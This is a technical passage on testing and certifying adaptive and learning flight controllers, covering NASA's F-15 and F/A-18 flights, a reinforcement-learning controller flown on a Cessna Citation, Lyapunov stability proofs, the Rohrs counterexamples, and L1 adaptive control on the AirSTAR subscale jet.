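To get permission to fly the F-15's learning network, NASA's engineers planned for the worst output they could think of and limited the harm it could do. Calise and Rysdyk had proved that errors would stay bounded, but their proof did not establish how violent a wrong command from the network could be, or whether the airframe would survive it. The engineers had to show that a prepared crew could survive a bad output within set limits of speed, altitude and manoeuvre, but not that learning would help after a failure.

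### From the network to the control surfaces

The F-15 had four redundant flight control channels and no mechanical backup. According to Bomben and colleagues, each channel had three processors. Two handled the conventional control laws and other routine functions, and the third ran the experimental control laws. The neural network ran on a separate research computer with no duplicate. Larson and colleagues explain that this simplified the hardware and software but added risk.

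A correction from the network reached the control surfaces in four steps:

1. The flight control computers sent the aircraft's measured motion and the pilot's commands to the research computer.
2. The network calculated a correction to the commanded acceleration in roll, pitch and yaw, and the research computer sent the three corrections back.
3. Safety monitors in the flight control computers limited the corrections, or disconnected the network if it broke a limit.
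4. The experimental control laws added the corrections to their own commands and moved the surfaces.

After a disconnection, the conventional control laws took over. The pilot also had three ways to disconnect the system by hand.

Every redundant channel depended on the same research computer for its corrections, so the usual protection, in which healthy channels outvote a faulty one, did not work against errors in that computer. The engineers' worst case was a hardover, in which a wrong command drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. The pilot also required that a disconnection during steady flight change the acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

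### Why fixed limits were not enough

The first safety monitor compared the aircraft's motion with fixed limits and disconnected the network if the aircraft exceeded any of them. The pilot could select a narrow or a wide set:

| Quantity | Narrow limits | Wide limits |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Sideslip angle | ±5° | ±5° |
| Bank angle | ±90° | ±180° |
| Pitch rate | ±45° per second | ±60° per second |
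| Roll rate | ±75° per second | ±300° per second |
| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Sideways acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |
| Mach number | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 feet | 15,000 to 35,000 feet |

In simulation, this monitor reacted too late or not at all. When engineers inserted a nose-up hardover, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. (The listed limit of 5 g may be measured from the 1 g of level flight.) With a hardover in roll, the monitor never disconnected the network, because the sideways acceleration stayed below the monitor's limit.

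The engineers then added a second monitor, the floating limiter, which acted on the network's corrections before they could move the aircraft. It placed a window around each correction and moved the window slowly to keep the correction at its centre. Inside the window, the correction could change at any speed. If the correction reached an edge, the limiter held it there, so that it could move no faster than the window, and signalled the network to stop learning. The limiter disconnected the network if the correction stayed at the edge too long, or immediately if the correction went outside a fixed outer range.

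In pitch, the limiter's window was 52 degrees per second squared, which probably means the distance from its centre to each edge. With no failure, once the settings had reached their final values, the window could move by 90 degrees per second squared each second, and the correction could stay at the edge for a tenth of a second before the limiter disconnected it. If a fault sent the correction from near zero to 250, the limiter would pass 52 at once and another 9 during the next tenth of a second, then disconnect, so the aircraft would receive at most about 61. In the simulated nose-up hardover, the floating limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g.

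It offered much less protection against a network gradually learning the wrong thing. At 90 per second, the window could follow a growing correction to the outer limit of 300 in about three seconds. It also would not respond to modest corrections that made the aircraft harder to fly. The monitors did not prevent the roll oscillation that one pilot gave ratings of 7 in 2006.

Unlike the network, the limiter also required information about the failure. Engineers wanted a tight window before a failure, a looser one during the three seconds after it, and another setting once the aircraft had steadied. They chose the window's speed separately for each type and size of failure. In pitch, its final speed was 60 for a stabilator stuck 4 degrees from its level-flight position, but only 1 or 20 for the canard failures. This was possible because the crew selected each failure from a menu. After real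 damage, someone would have to identify the damage before anyone could select the right setting.

### Keeping the structure within its limits

The simulated failures left the control surfaces in unusual combinations, which could overload one part of the airframe even in a gentle manoeuvre. The team first tried to run a model that predicted 45 loads at 20 places on the aircraft as another on-board safety monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. Bomben and colleagues later judged that it would also have been too inaccurate, since engineers had to adjust its limits after comparing them with flight measurements.

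They used the model on the ground instead. For the 2006 flights, they allowed only manoeuvres whose highest predicted load was no more than 70 percent of the design limit, the greatest load a part was designed to carry. The remaining 30 percent was a reserve in case loads were higher than predicted. Most measured loads stayed below 70 percent, but some on the ailerons reached 84 percent.

Larson and colleagues describe a more systematic check for the revised network, with a cutoff of 80 percent. The simulation repeated each planned manoeuvre with a hardover half a second later on each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. In one case with a canard failure, the aircraft peaked at about 2.5 g with the floating limiter and 11 g without it. Without the limiter, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded twice the design limit.

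In some of these runs, the limiter disconnected a network that had no fault, in a few cases almost immediately after it was switched on. This typically happened in pitch with the largest stabilator and canard failures, when a pilot would most want the network's help. The engineers resolved this by replacing the simulation's programmed stick movements with recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the reduced stability. That made the test more realistic, but whether the network stayed connected then depended partly on how the pilot flew.

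### Faults in the code and the cockpit

Engineers designed the network as a block diagram, and a software tool converted the diagram into code. To check the conversion, they ran the same inputs through the diagram, then through the code on an ordinary computer, and then through the research computer connected to a simulated aircraft. The research computer's results never matched exactly because the data bus carried each number with less precision, so the engineers accepted small differences.

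Formal testing of the revised software followed a written plan. Each requirement had its own test procedure, and both the person running the test and a witness judged whether the software passed. They recorded every failure in a discrepancy report. The team corrected some faults by changing a settings file. The other faults would have required a new version of the program, but the team considered them minor and flew the software without fixing them.

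Boeing had tested the earlier version in St. Louis with real flight control computers, cockpit displays and a simulated aircraft. Pilots there found several cases where the cockpit controls did not behave as specified. The project decided to accept these problems too and save its limited money for other work.

The cockpit controls offered about 450 combinations of settings, and the team tested a small subset of them. Switching on the network with a simulated failure could take 14 switch and button presses. Before each press, the control room gave permission, the crew confirmed the selection aloud, and the control room checked it against the aircraft's data. The procedure protected the aircraft from known software faults, but it required a trained crew and a room full of engineers.

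### Building up in flight

In flight, the team added one source of risk at a time. Pilots first flew the experimental control laws without the network, then with the network on an aircraft with no failures, then with the canard failures, and last with the stuck stabilator. Within each group of failures, they started with the mildest. They tapped the stick to check for structural vibration, performed doublets and frequency sweeps, and then flew rolls and turns at up to 4g. They also deliberately disconnected the system during turns and rolls and found the resulting jolts benign.

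The team did not test stabilator offsets larger than 4 degrees, because a sudden return to the conventional controller might have jolted the aircraft too much. A simulated failure exists only in software, so a pilot who disconnects the experiment gets a healthy aircraft back. After real damage, disconnecting would return control to a conventional controller that might not be able to fly the aircraft.

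### A simpler adaptive controller

By 2009 NASA was looking for an adaptive controller that would be easier to check. It asked universities, companies and other agencies for ideas and held a workshop in Chicago. This led to tests on a modified F/A-18. *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*, by Pavlock, Larson and Less, describes the aim as finding out whether traditional flight qualification could adequately cover a very simple adaptive controller that was still useful. Five pilots made ten research flights, the last in January 2011.

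Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, list what makes a controller hard to verify: calculations that need special protection, such as division by a number that might be zero; settings that engineers have to tune; and the number of inputs and outputs. The F-15's three networks had 23 weights. The simplest F/A-18 version had essentially one adjustable number in pitch and one in roll. Leaving out some constants, its rule for roll was

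added roll acceleration = *θp*

rate of change of *θ* = *Gep*

where *p* is the roll rate, *e* is the reference model's roll rate minus the measured one, *G* is the adaptation gain and *θ* is the adjustable number. If the aircraft loses some of its natural damping, it rolls faster than the model. In a roll to the right, *p* is then positive and *e* is negative, so *θ* falls below zero and the controller begins to resist the roll. In effect, it replaces the missing damping.

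This version had a weakness in simulation. When the pilot moved the stick rapidly, or when the failure was not one that *θ* could cancel, some error always remained and *θ* kept changing. Eventually the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could and the aircraft became unstable. The team therefore built two more elaborate versions:

| Version | What it added | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
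| sMRAC | nothing | unstable in some simulations, but no significant side effects in flight |
| onMRAC | slower learning during large motions, and a term that restrained *θ* | severe roll oscillation in flight |
| onMRAC+ | the onMRAC changes, plus a second number in each axis to cancel outside disturbances | overshoots in pitch on the healthy aircraft |

### Clearing the F/A-18

The F/A-18 was tested over a narrower range of speeds and altitudes than the F-15. NASA called this range the "Class B" envelope. Analysis had shown that a hardover anywhere inside it would not overload the aircraft and would leave the pilot enough height to recover. Software disconnected the experiment if the aircraft left the envelope, and a floating limiter gave additional protection. The engineers tuned the adaptive controllers for a single condition, 240 knots at 25,000 feet.

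Engineers introduced the hardware and software in stages. First they copied the aircraft's normal control laws into the research processors and compared the copy with the original in flight. Next they sent commands through the additional research computers and back unchanged to test the connections and timing. They then flew dynamic inversion without adaptation. Miller reports in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* that the results agreed well with simulation and that handling was good, with some notable deficiencies. Pilots switched on adaptation only after these flights.

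One simulated failure removed 80 percent of the aircraft's pitch damping. Another reduced its roll damping by 117 percent, which reversed the sign, so the aircraft tended to speed up a roll instead of resisting it. All three adaptive versions followed the reference model better than dynamic inversion alone. They also improved pilots' ratings for moving to a new position, but helped less consistently with holding it precisely.

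The most serious problem came when a pilot tested onMRAC with the roll failure while flying close behind another aircraft. Air swirling from the lead aircraft's wingtip pushed steadily on one side of his aircraft, causing a lasting roll error. The learning rule responded as if missing damping had caused the error. At first *θ* had the right value to cancel the failure, but a roll to one side drove it to zero, which brought the failure back. About two seconds later, another roll drove *θ* equally far in the wrong direction, which roughly doubled the effect of the failure. The pilot was soon in a severe oscillation.

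The controller's simple design, with so few adjustable numbers, let engineers find the cause in the recordings and propose a filter to remove steady errors before they reached the learning rule. But a certifier would need them to find such a problem before flight, and their simulations and tests had not revealed this one.

An automatic pass mark might not have revealed poor handling either. With the pitch failure, onMRAC reduced one pilot's fine-tracking error to about what it was in the healthy aircraft under dynamic inversion. He still rated the handling 5, compared with 2 for the healthy aircraft, because the nose moved in ways he did not want.

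Pavlock and colleagues also report that pilots had practised the planned tasks in the simulator but often skipped the manoeuvres needed to set them up, and that in flight the nose bobbed during those manoeuvres. They conclude that tests should cover the whole flight and include pilots with widely different techniques, and that full-scale flight testing is critical before adaptive controllers can enter operational use. Traditional methods were therefore good enough to get a simple adaptive controller into the air under close supervision, but they did not predict how it would behave with a pilot.

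### Learning from nothing on a Cessna Citation

The German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology took pilots out of the learning process when they tested a new controller on a Cessna Citation II business jet. They ran 36 trials between November 2022 and December 2023. The Citation's approval under CS-25, the European rules for large aircraft, did not cover the learning controller.

The controller was indirect and started each trial with no model of the aircraft. For about 20 seconds, it moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and used least squares to estimate how the aircraft responded. It then used reinforcement learning, a method that improves decisions by trial and feedback, to choose surface movements that kept tracking error and control effort small. It updated its estimate of the aircraft 1,000 times a second and its estimate of future costs 20 times a second. Learning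 stopped before the final tracking test in the first ten trials but continued throughout later trials.

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, set out 15 requirements and checked 11. They did not check turbulence, the speed and overshoot of the response, engine failure or handling qualities. Their verification had several steps:

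- They simulated the controller, converted it to code and simulated it again.
- They compared different speeds and found that accuracy varied, so they scheduled one of the learning settings with airspeed and air density. The adaptive controller thus needed a schedule of its own.
- They had a search program look for the combination of modelling errors that made tracking worst, and then retuned the controller for that case.
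- They connected the flight computer to the real aircraft on the ground and checked its sensors and actuators.

They had also planned to run the flight computer against a simulated aircraft, but the model was not ready in the form they needed. The search for the worst case varied the aircraft's damping and control effectiveness by only 10 percent either way. That is a reasonable allowance for modeling errors in an undamaged aircraft, but losing half an elevator would change these values much more.

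The flights were tightly limited. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, describe a controller that handled either pitch or roll, but not both, and followed computer-generated commands. Engineers watched its data live and, after each trial, erased everything it had learned. The flights therefore could not show what happens when learning builds up over hours or months.

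Four of the eight trials in November 2022 failed to meet the specification. In two of them, the controller's model of the aircraft had the wrong sign, so it predicted the opposite of a control surface's real effect. As with the reversed aileron, the controller's corrections then made the error worse. The preparatory simulations had not prevented this. After the researchers let learning continue throughout each trial, only two of the remaining 26 failed. But the researchers had also gained experience by then, and most of the later trials repeated similar roll commands.

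Pilots tested whether the controller could adapt by lowering the landing gear or extending the flaps, which changes the aircraft's aerodynamics. The controller coped when they did this before it took over, although the response oscillated slightly with the flaps fully extended to 40 degrees. In December 2023, pilots made the changes while the controller was flying the aircraft. It handled the lowering of the landing gear once and the extension of the flaps to 15 degrees three times, but the trial failed both times the pilots then extended the flaps to 40 degrees.

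## What does a mathematical stability proof establish?

A stability proof can cover every command and any length of flight, as long as the aircraft meets the proof's assumptions, whereas a flight test covers only the commands, gusts and failures that occur during it. Most proofs for adaptive controllers follow a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. Engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which is an energy-like quantity, and show that errors stay bounded by showing that this quantity never grows.

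### One proof in full

Let *x* be the pitch rate of an aircraft that is unstable without its controller, and let *u* be the control input:

*x*′ = *x* + *u*

The prime means the rate of change per second. The controller applies *u* = −*kx* + *r*, where *r* is the pilot's command and *k* is the gain, so the aircraft follows *x*′ = (1 − *k*)*x* + *r*. The reference model is

*x*ₘ′ = −2*x*ₘ + *r*

With *k* = 3 the aircraft and the model behave identically. The controller does not contain this number, because damage could change it. Instead it starts from *k* = 0 and adjusts the gain according to

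*k*′ = *gxe*

where *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ is the tracking error and *g* is the adaptation gain. If the aircraft is pitching up faster than the model, *x* and *e* are both positive, so *k* rises and slows the aircraft down. The proof takes three steps:

1. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives *e*′ = (1 − *k*)*x* + 2*x*ₘ. Since *x*ₘ = *x* − *e*, this is the same as *e*′ = −2*e* − (*k* − 3)*x*.
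2. The Lyapunov function adds the squared tracking error to the squared gain error: *V* = *e*²/2 + (*k* − 3)²/(2*g*).
3. Its rate of change is *V*′ = *ee*′ + (*k* − 3)*k*′/*g* = −2*e*² − (*k* − 3)*xe* + (*k* − 3)*xe* = −2*e*².

The update law is designed so that the last two terms cancel. The remainder is never positive, so *V* never grows.

If the flight starts with *e* = 0 and *k* = 0, *V* starts at 9/(2*g*). Neither part of *V* can exceed that total, so *e*² is at most 9/*g* and the error is at most 3/√*g*, which is 3 for *g* = 1 and 0.3 for *g* = 100. The gain also stays between 0 and 6.

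The error must also eventually vanish. *V* decreases at a rate of 2*e*² per second and cannot fall below zero, so errors of the same size cannot keep recurring forever. Making this argument rigorous requires Barbalat's lemma, which *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a course by a Boeing control engineer, covers alongside Lyapunov's method. It also requires the pilot's command to stay within some limit.

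### Good tracking with the wrong gain

The proof shows that *e* goes to zero, but not that *k* goes to 3. Suppose *g* = 1, the pilot commands nothing, the reference model is at rest, and a gust gives the aircraft a pitch rate while *k* is still 0. In this case (*k* − 1)² + *x*² stays constant, so the final gain can be calculated exactly:

| Pitch rate after the gust | Final gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.12 |
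| 1 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 4.16 |

The pitch rate dies away each time, and learning stops with it. The gain that remains depends on the size of the gust.

The controller needs persistent excitation to find the true value. With one adjustable gain, any steady nonzero command is enough. With two, such as one gain on the pitch rate and another on the pilot's command, a steady command fixes only a combination of them, so the pair can lie anywhere along a line. The same was true of the two network weights in the roll example.

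Engineers could add a test signal to keep the aircraft moving. Jacklin notes that this improves learning but makes steady flight less accurate. *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, by Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues, rules out such a signal for a flight controller. It can shake the structure, disturb the other axes and provoke pilot-induced oscillations, and on a damaged aircraft it could make matters worse.

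### Speed and delay

The proof also gives no general rate of learning, because the rate depends on the pilot's commands. With *g* = 1, small gain errors in the example fade with a time constant of one second under a steady command of 2, but about 200 seconds under a command of 0.2. Xargay and colleagues consider the first two or three seconds after a failure decisive for keeping an aircraft within the range where engineers understand its aerodynamics.

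Raising *g* looks like the answer, since it also tightens the bound on the error. But with a command of 2 and *g* = 100, the gain swings past 3 and back about 1.6 times a second, and the swings still fade with a time constant of one second. The controller also becomes much less tolerant of delay. The time-delay margin is the longest extra delay the loop can tolerate before oscillations start to grow. For small disturbances around a steady command of 2, it works out as follows:

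| Adaptation gain *g* | Proven limit on the error | Time-delay margin (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (*k* fixed at 3) | none needed | 0.44 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.002 |

At high gains the margin is roughly 2/*g* seconds, so each tenfold increase in *g* cuts the margin to a tenth. The second column improves with every row, even as the controller becomes unusable. The F-15's signal delay of 0.05 to 0.06 seconds exceeds this example's margin at *g* = 100.

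The proof does not account for this because it assumes no delay. The two terms in step 3 cancel only if the *x* that moves the aircraft and the *x* that changes the gain are equal at each instant. With a delay, the control acts on an older value of *x*, and the terms no longer cancel.

### The Rohrs counterexamples

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved stability for several families of adaptive controller. The proofs assumed that engineers knew how many stages of lag separated the control input from the response. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the controllers could become unstable when that assumption was slightly wrong.

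They simulated a controller designed for a system with a single lag of one second. The simulated system had two more lags, both heavily damped, which together delayed slow signals by about 0.13 seconds. Engineers call such missing detail unmodelled dynamics, and every real aircraft has some, in its actuators and its flexible structure for example. The loop was stable at its starting gains. The group then tried different commands and disturbances:

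| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 plus an oscillation of 1.85 at 2.6 cycles per second | none | unstable |
| 0.3 plus an oscillation of 2.0 at 1.3 cycles per second | none | no instability seen |
| steady 2.0 | 0.5 at 2.6 cycles per second | unstable |
| steady 2.0 | 0.5 at 1.3 cycles per second | appeared to settle, then unstable |
| zero | steady 3.0 | settled for a long time, then unstable |

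At 2.6 cycles per second, the lags delayed the response by half a cycle, so corrections arrived with the wrong sign. The update law made this worse because it multiplies the error by another signal and accumulates the result. If both signals oscillate at the same frequency, their product usually has a steady part, which keeps moving the gain in one direction. The gain eventually reached a value that made the loop unstable. The growing gains of the F-15's Generation II network had a similar cause.

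The slower disturbance caused instability by parameter drift, in which a gain keeps changing although the output looks settled. In the example with one gain, suppose the command is zero and the pitch-rate sensor reads too high by a constant amount *d*. The controller acts on the measured rate *y*, and the update law becomes *k*′ = *gy*². Since *y*² is never negative, the gain can only rise. As it rises, *y* shrinks to about *d*/(*k* − 1) in size, which slows the drift but never stops it.

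If the loop also has a delay of 0.1 seconds, it becomes unstable when *k* reaches about 15. Starting from the correct gain of 3 with *g* = 1, a sensor error of 1 brings the loop to that point in about 15 minutes, and a sensor error of 0.1 takes about 26 hours. Until then the measured error keeps shrinking, so the controller would appear to be improving in the recordings. A 45-minute research flight would be long enough to reveal only the larger sensor error. Rohrs and colleagues found the same pattern in their system, where the time to instability varied inversely with the square of the disturbance remaining in the output.

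Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in 1983 that existing adaptive algorithms were not a serious practical alternative to other methods. Their 1985 journal version, which has the same title, softened this conclusion. It accepted adaptive control where engineers could guarantee stability in some other way, for example by switching to a backup controller known to be stable. It also discussed persistent excitation as a cure. This can help, but the excitation has to be strong at low frequencies, and the system may still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

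The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, one of the inventors of the self-tuning regulator, an influential indirect adaptive controller. Åström explained that under a steady command, all the gains along a line work equally well, and the drift is movement along that line. He suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too low, switching off adaptation, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data." He also thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment" as a young PhD.

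The counterexamples show that a correct stability proof for a model can fail to apply to a system very close to it. They do not show that every adaptive controller will go unstable in service, because the simulated controllers had no protection against drift, and the group made the fast command large so that instability would appear within a reasonable simulation time.

### Remedies for drift

Several changes to the update law can stop the drift, but each gives up part of the original result. The faulty-sensor examples show which part, with *g* equal to 1 and the sensor reading too high by 1.

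With a **dead zone** of 0.2, the gain stops rising at 6. But the engineers must know how large the disturbance can be. If the sensor error were 5, the gain would not stop rising until it reached 26, well past the point where a delay of 0.1 seconds makes the system unstable. A dead zone also leaves small errors uncorrected, as it did in the F-15's roll oscillation.

**Sigma-modification** constantly pulls the gain towards zero. The update law becomes

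*k*′ = *g*(*xe* − *σk*)

where *σ* is a small positive number. With *σ* = 0.1, the gain settles at 2.87 despite the faulty sensor. The cost appears when the sensor is accurate. With a steady command of 2, the pitch rate settles at 1.22 instead of 1, because some error has to remain to hold the gain up against the pull. In quiet flight the controller forgets. With no command and no error, *k* decays from 3 to below 1 in 11 seconds, and the aircraft is then unstable. The slightest disturbance grows until the gain recovers, and after some slow swings the aircraft settles at a pitch rate of 0.32 in one direction or the other, although the pilot has commanded zero.

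**Error-modification**, the *μ* term in Calise and Rysdyk's network, pulls the gain towards zero only while there is an error:

*k*′ = *g*(*xe* − *μ*|*e*|*k*)

With *μ* = 0.1, the drift stops at 3.7. In quiet flight the gain keeps its value, which solves the worst problem with sigma-modification. But in light turbulence the errors are both positive and negative, so their effects on the first term largely cancel, while the second term always pulls the gain in the same direction. Gusts can therefore make a correct gain decay even though they are unrelated to it.

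Engineers can also use a method called projection to keep the gain within preset limits. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a form of projection makes an adaptive controller robust to unmodelled dynamics, if the aircraft is linear and unchanging and sensors measure all of its motion. This result is much more useful for certification, but someone still has to choose the limits. The controller cannot fully correct for damage that requires a gain outside them, as with the F-15 network weight that stopped at −0.5.

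### From one gain to a network

In the example, some value of *k* matches the reference model exactly. A network has no such perfect setting, because a sum of a limited number of curves cannot reproduce the real aerodynamics everywhere. The difference left over with the best possible weights is the approximation error. Adding it to the example as *ε* gives

*V*′ = −2*e*² + *εe*

If *ε* never exceeds 0.4 in size, *V* still falls whenever the tracking error is above 0.2. Below that, *V* can grow while the gain drifts, so network controllers need one of the remedies above. The proof can then show that the error and the weights stay bounded, but it can no longer show that the error goes to zero. Calise and Rysdyk prove this kind of result for their network.

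The bound can be too loose to be useful. With *g* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and an approximation error of up to 0.4, a standard version of the calculation guarantees only that the tracking error will eventually stay below about 3.1. With a steady command of 2 and no approximation error, the actual error was 0.22. A more careful calculation might narrow the gap, but a bound more than ten times the typical error would be little help to an engineer who needs to know whether the aircraft will exceed its structural limits.

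Adding curves to the network makes *ε* smaller but also adds weights, and identifying more weights takes more varied flying. The limit on *ε* applies only within a certain range of speeds and angles, so the proof has to show that the aircraft never leaves that range. After damage, nobody knows in advance how large *ε* is within that range.

### Jacklin's objections

In 2008 Jacklin accepted that Lyapunov theory is sound, but thought it might never provide the assurance that certification needs. He objected that the proofs don't show how fast the system learns, fail if damage changes the aircraft, provide no measure like gain and phase margins, and make sense to few engineers outside control theory.

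The first objection is right for adaptive controllers but wrong for the kind of fixed linear system he used to illustrate it. For example, if *x*′ = −2*x*, then *V* = *x*² gives *V*′ = −4*V*, so *x* halves about every 0.35 seconds. In the adaptive example, *V*′ = −2*e*² contains the tracking error but not the gain error. This makes *V*′ negative semidefinite, meaning that it can be zero while *V* is not. If the pilot commands nothing and the aircraft is perfectly still, *k* can stay at 0 for an hour, and the proof still holds.

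The objection about damage is too broad. Jacklin is right that a proof for one fixed set of characteristics is worthless once they change, but an adaptive proof treats some of them as unknown from the start. Suppose *k* has reached 3 when damage makes the aircraft more unstable, so that *x*′ = 4*x* + *u*. At that moment the ideal gain becomes 6, *V* is again 9/(2*g*), and the same limit on the error applies.

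But this works only for damage of the expected form. If the elevator loses half its effect, the pilot's command also arrives at half strength, and no value of *k* can match the reference model, so the controller would need a second adjustable gain. If the elevator's effect reverses, the update law moves the gain in the wrong direction. Someone therefore has to show that the proof covers the damage, and Rushby's doubts about damage assumptions apply here too. He also observes that engineers normally check stability against a model, but an adaptive controller learns its model in flight. He thinks advanced control theory might overcome that difficulty.

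Jacklin argues that the usual stability margins have no meaning for a controller whose gains keep changing, though engineers can calculate them in simulation one point at a time. Like Bosworth's margins for the F-15, the time-delay margins in the table above describe the aircraft only after the gain has settled. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, confirms that practically meaningful margins remained an open problem long after the theory of the early 1980s. Its solution covers a class of linear time-invariant systems in which sensors can measure the full state.

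Finally, Jacklin doubts that a designated engineering representative or an FAA official would give much weight to a proof that only specialists can follow. Machine-checked proofs, such as those by Ashish Tiwari that Rushby mentions, can remove doubts about the algebra. But the official would still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions fit the aircraft, which depends more on knowledge of aircraft than of mathematics.

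### L1 adaptive control

Naira Hovakimyan, Chengyu Cao and their colleagues developed L1 adaptive control partly in answer to these problems. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, promise "guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation", a combination that the time-delay table seems to rule out. The name refers to the mathematical measure they use to choose a filter. The controller works in four steps:

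1. A predictor, which has the behaviour the designers want, computes how the aircraft should be moving, given the control input and the current estimate of everything the model leaves out.
2. The difference between the predicted and measured motion corrects that estimate, as fast as the computer allows.
3. The controller calculates a command that would cancel the estimated disturbance.
4. A low-pass filter removes the rapid part of the command before it reaches the control surfaces.

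In L1 adaptive control, the high gain is in the estimation, and a filter keeps the rapid changes in the estimates from reaching the actuators. The University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* describes the method's main contribution as arbitrarily fast adaptation with a time-delay margin that stays above zero.

Applying the method to the earlier example shows why this can be true. Write the aircraft as *x*′ = −2*x* + *u* + *h*, where *h* is everything missing from the desired behaviour, and suppose the estimation is so fast that the controller always has the exact value of *h*. The filter reacts at a speed *ω*. The algebra then gives

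*u* = −*ωx* + *ω* × (the accumulated value of *r* − 2*x*)

The adaptation gain has disappeared, so it can no longer reduce the margin. With *ω* = 10, the loop tolerates a delay of about 0.13 seconds in the example, where the aircraft's natural growth rate is 1. Without delay, it remains stable for any aircraft with a growth rate below 10. Raising *ω* to 20 extends that limit to 20 but reduces the example aircraft's delay margin to 0.07 seconds. Designers can work out this trade-off with ordinary methods, which is an advantage for certification.

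However, the formula describes an ordinary controller with fixed gains, so in this idealised limit the estimation adds nothing a conventional design could not provide. Real L1 controllers estimate at a finite speed, so they match the formula only approximately.

Other specialists in adaptive control have disputed the benefits. *L1-Adaptive control* (2014) compares the method with existing model reference adaptive control on a simple system with full measurements, and finds that the added filter makes both performance and robustness worse. *What is L1 adaptive control* says that published comparisons favouring L1 are misleading because they do not show what causes the improvement. It also points out that adaptive control already used filters.

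Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of adaptation gain, *g*. In the example, conventional adaptation with *g* = 1 tolerates a delay of 0.39 seconds, three times as much as the L1 version with *ω* = 10. With *g* = 100, conventional adaptation tolerates only 0.02 seconds, about a sixth as much as the same L1 version. Comparing delay tolerance therefore favours the critics at low gain and L1 at high gain.

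### L1 on the AirSTAR aircraft

NASA tested L1 on AirSTAR, a research system built around a remotely piloted jet. Gregory, Xargay and colleagues describe the aircraft in *L1 Adaptive Control Law in support of Large Flight Envelope Modeling Work* as a 5.5-percent-scale airliner that had a 6.5-foot wingspan and weighed 54 pounds. NASA could use it to explore stalls and failures that would be too dangerous with people on board.

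Before the flights, a pilot compared L1 with the aircraft's fixed-gain controller in a simulator. He had one second to reach an angle of attack of 8 degrees and then had to hold it for two seconds. The engineers reduced the aircraft's pitch stability by moving two sections of the elevator in a destabilising way, which also made those sections unavailable to the controller. Xargay and colleagues report these Cooper-Harper ratings and levels:

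| Loss of natural pitch stability | L1 | Fixed-gain controller |
|---|---|---|
| none | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| 50% | Level 1 | 4 |
| 75% | Level 1 | 5 |
| 100% | 4, with some oscillation | Level 3, close to uncontrollable |

The L1 controller lost performance much more gradually. Xargay and colleagues call the results preliminary because the pilot flew the tasks without training or repetition. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of adaptation from that of other design differences, since the fixed-gain controller had its own structure and tuning.

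L1 first flew on AirSTAR on 24 March 2010. It controlled the aircraft for about 14 minutes of a 16-minute flight, according to the developers' account in the University of Illinois' *March '10 Deployment*. The engineers reduced the aircraft's pitch and lateral stability to neutral at the same time, and at the end also locked two elevator segments. The pilot flew the planned pattern satisfactorily.

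By September 2010 the team was using the L1 controller to calibrate the aircraft's airflow sensors. It updated its estimates 600 times a second. The designers had chosen the filters for a time-delay margin of at least 0.125 seconds and a gain margin of 2, based on a linear model at 80 knots and 1,000 feet. They kept the same filters throughout the flights but scheduled the predictor for very high speeds and for flight beyond the stall. The aircraft followed its commanded angle of attack to between 13 and 14 degrees, past the stall at about 12 degrees.

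In one test, the team commanded a sideslip of 8 degrees while the pilot tried to keep the wings level. The ailerons reached their limits and could not stop the roll. The pilot held the stick to one side, so the controller reduced the rudder, and the aircraft settled at a sideslip of about 7.5 degrees. Gregory and colleagues had not expected this behavior and regard it as graceful degradation. The result is encouraging, but a simulation had predicted that the aircraft could just reach 8 degrees, so the design model was wrong at this point.

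*Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011) used the Rohrs counterexamples as a flight test. The team, which included Valavani from the original group, added artificial unmodelled dynamics to a small unmanned aircraft, and the L1 controller remained stable. This result directly addresses the 1983 examples, though by 2011 they had been known for almost three decades and designers could prepare for them.

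Boeing engineers took a different approach on AirSTAR. *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, by Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, describes flights of a robust fixed-gain controller with and without an adaptive addition. Because the underlying controller stays the same, any difference in how the aircraft flies can be attributed to adaptation.

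## What tools were built to test a controller that changes itself?

Flight tests and proofs each cover only some of the damage an aircraft might suffer, so engineers built other tools to test adaptive controllers. Some search for failures in simulation, some monitor the controller as it learns, and some check its logic or equations by computer. Jacklin argues that conventional methods already cover most of an adaptive controller's software. The remaining task is to show that the learning reaches correct values, remains stable and finishes soon enough to help.

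### Searching for failures in simulation

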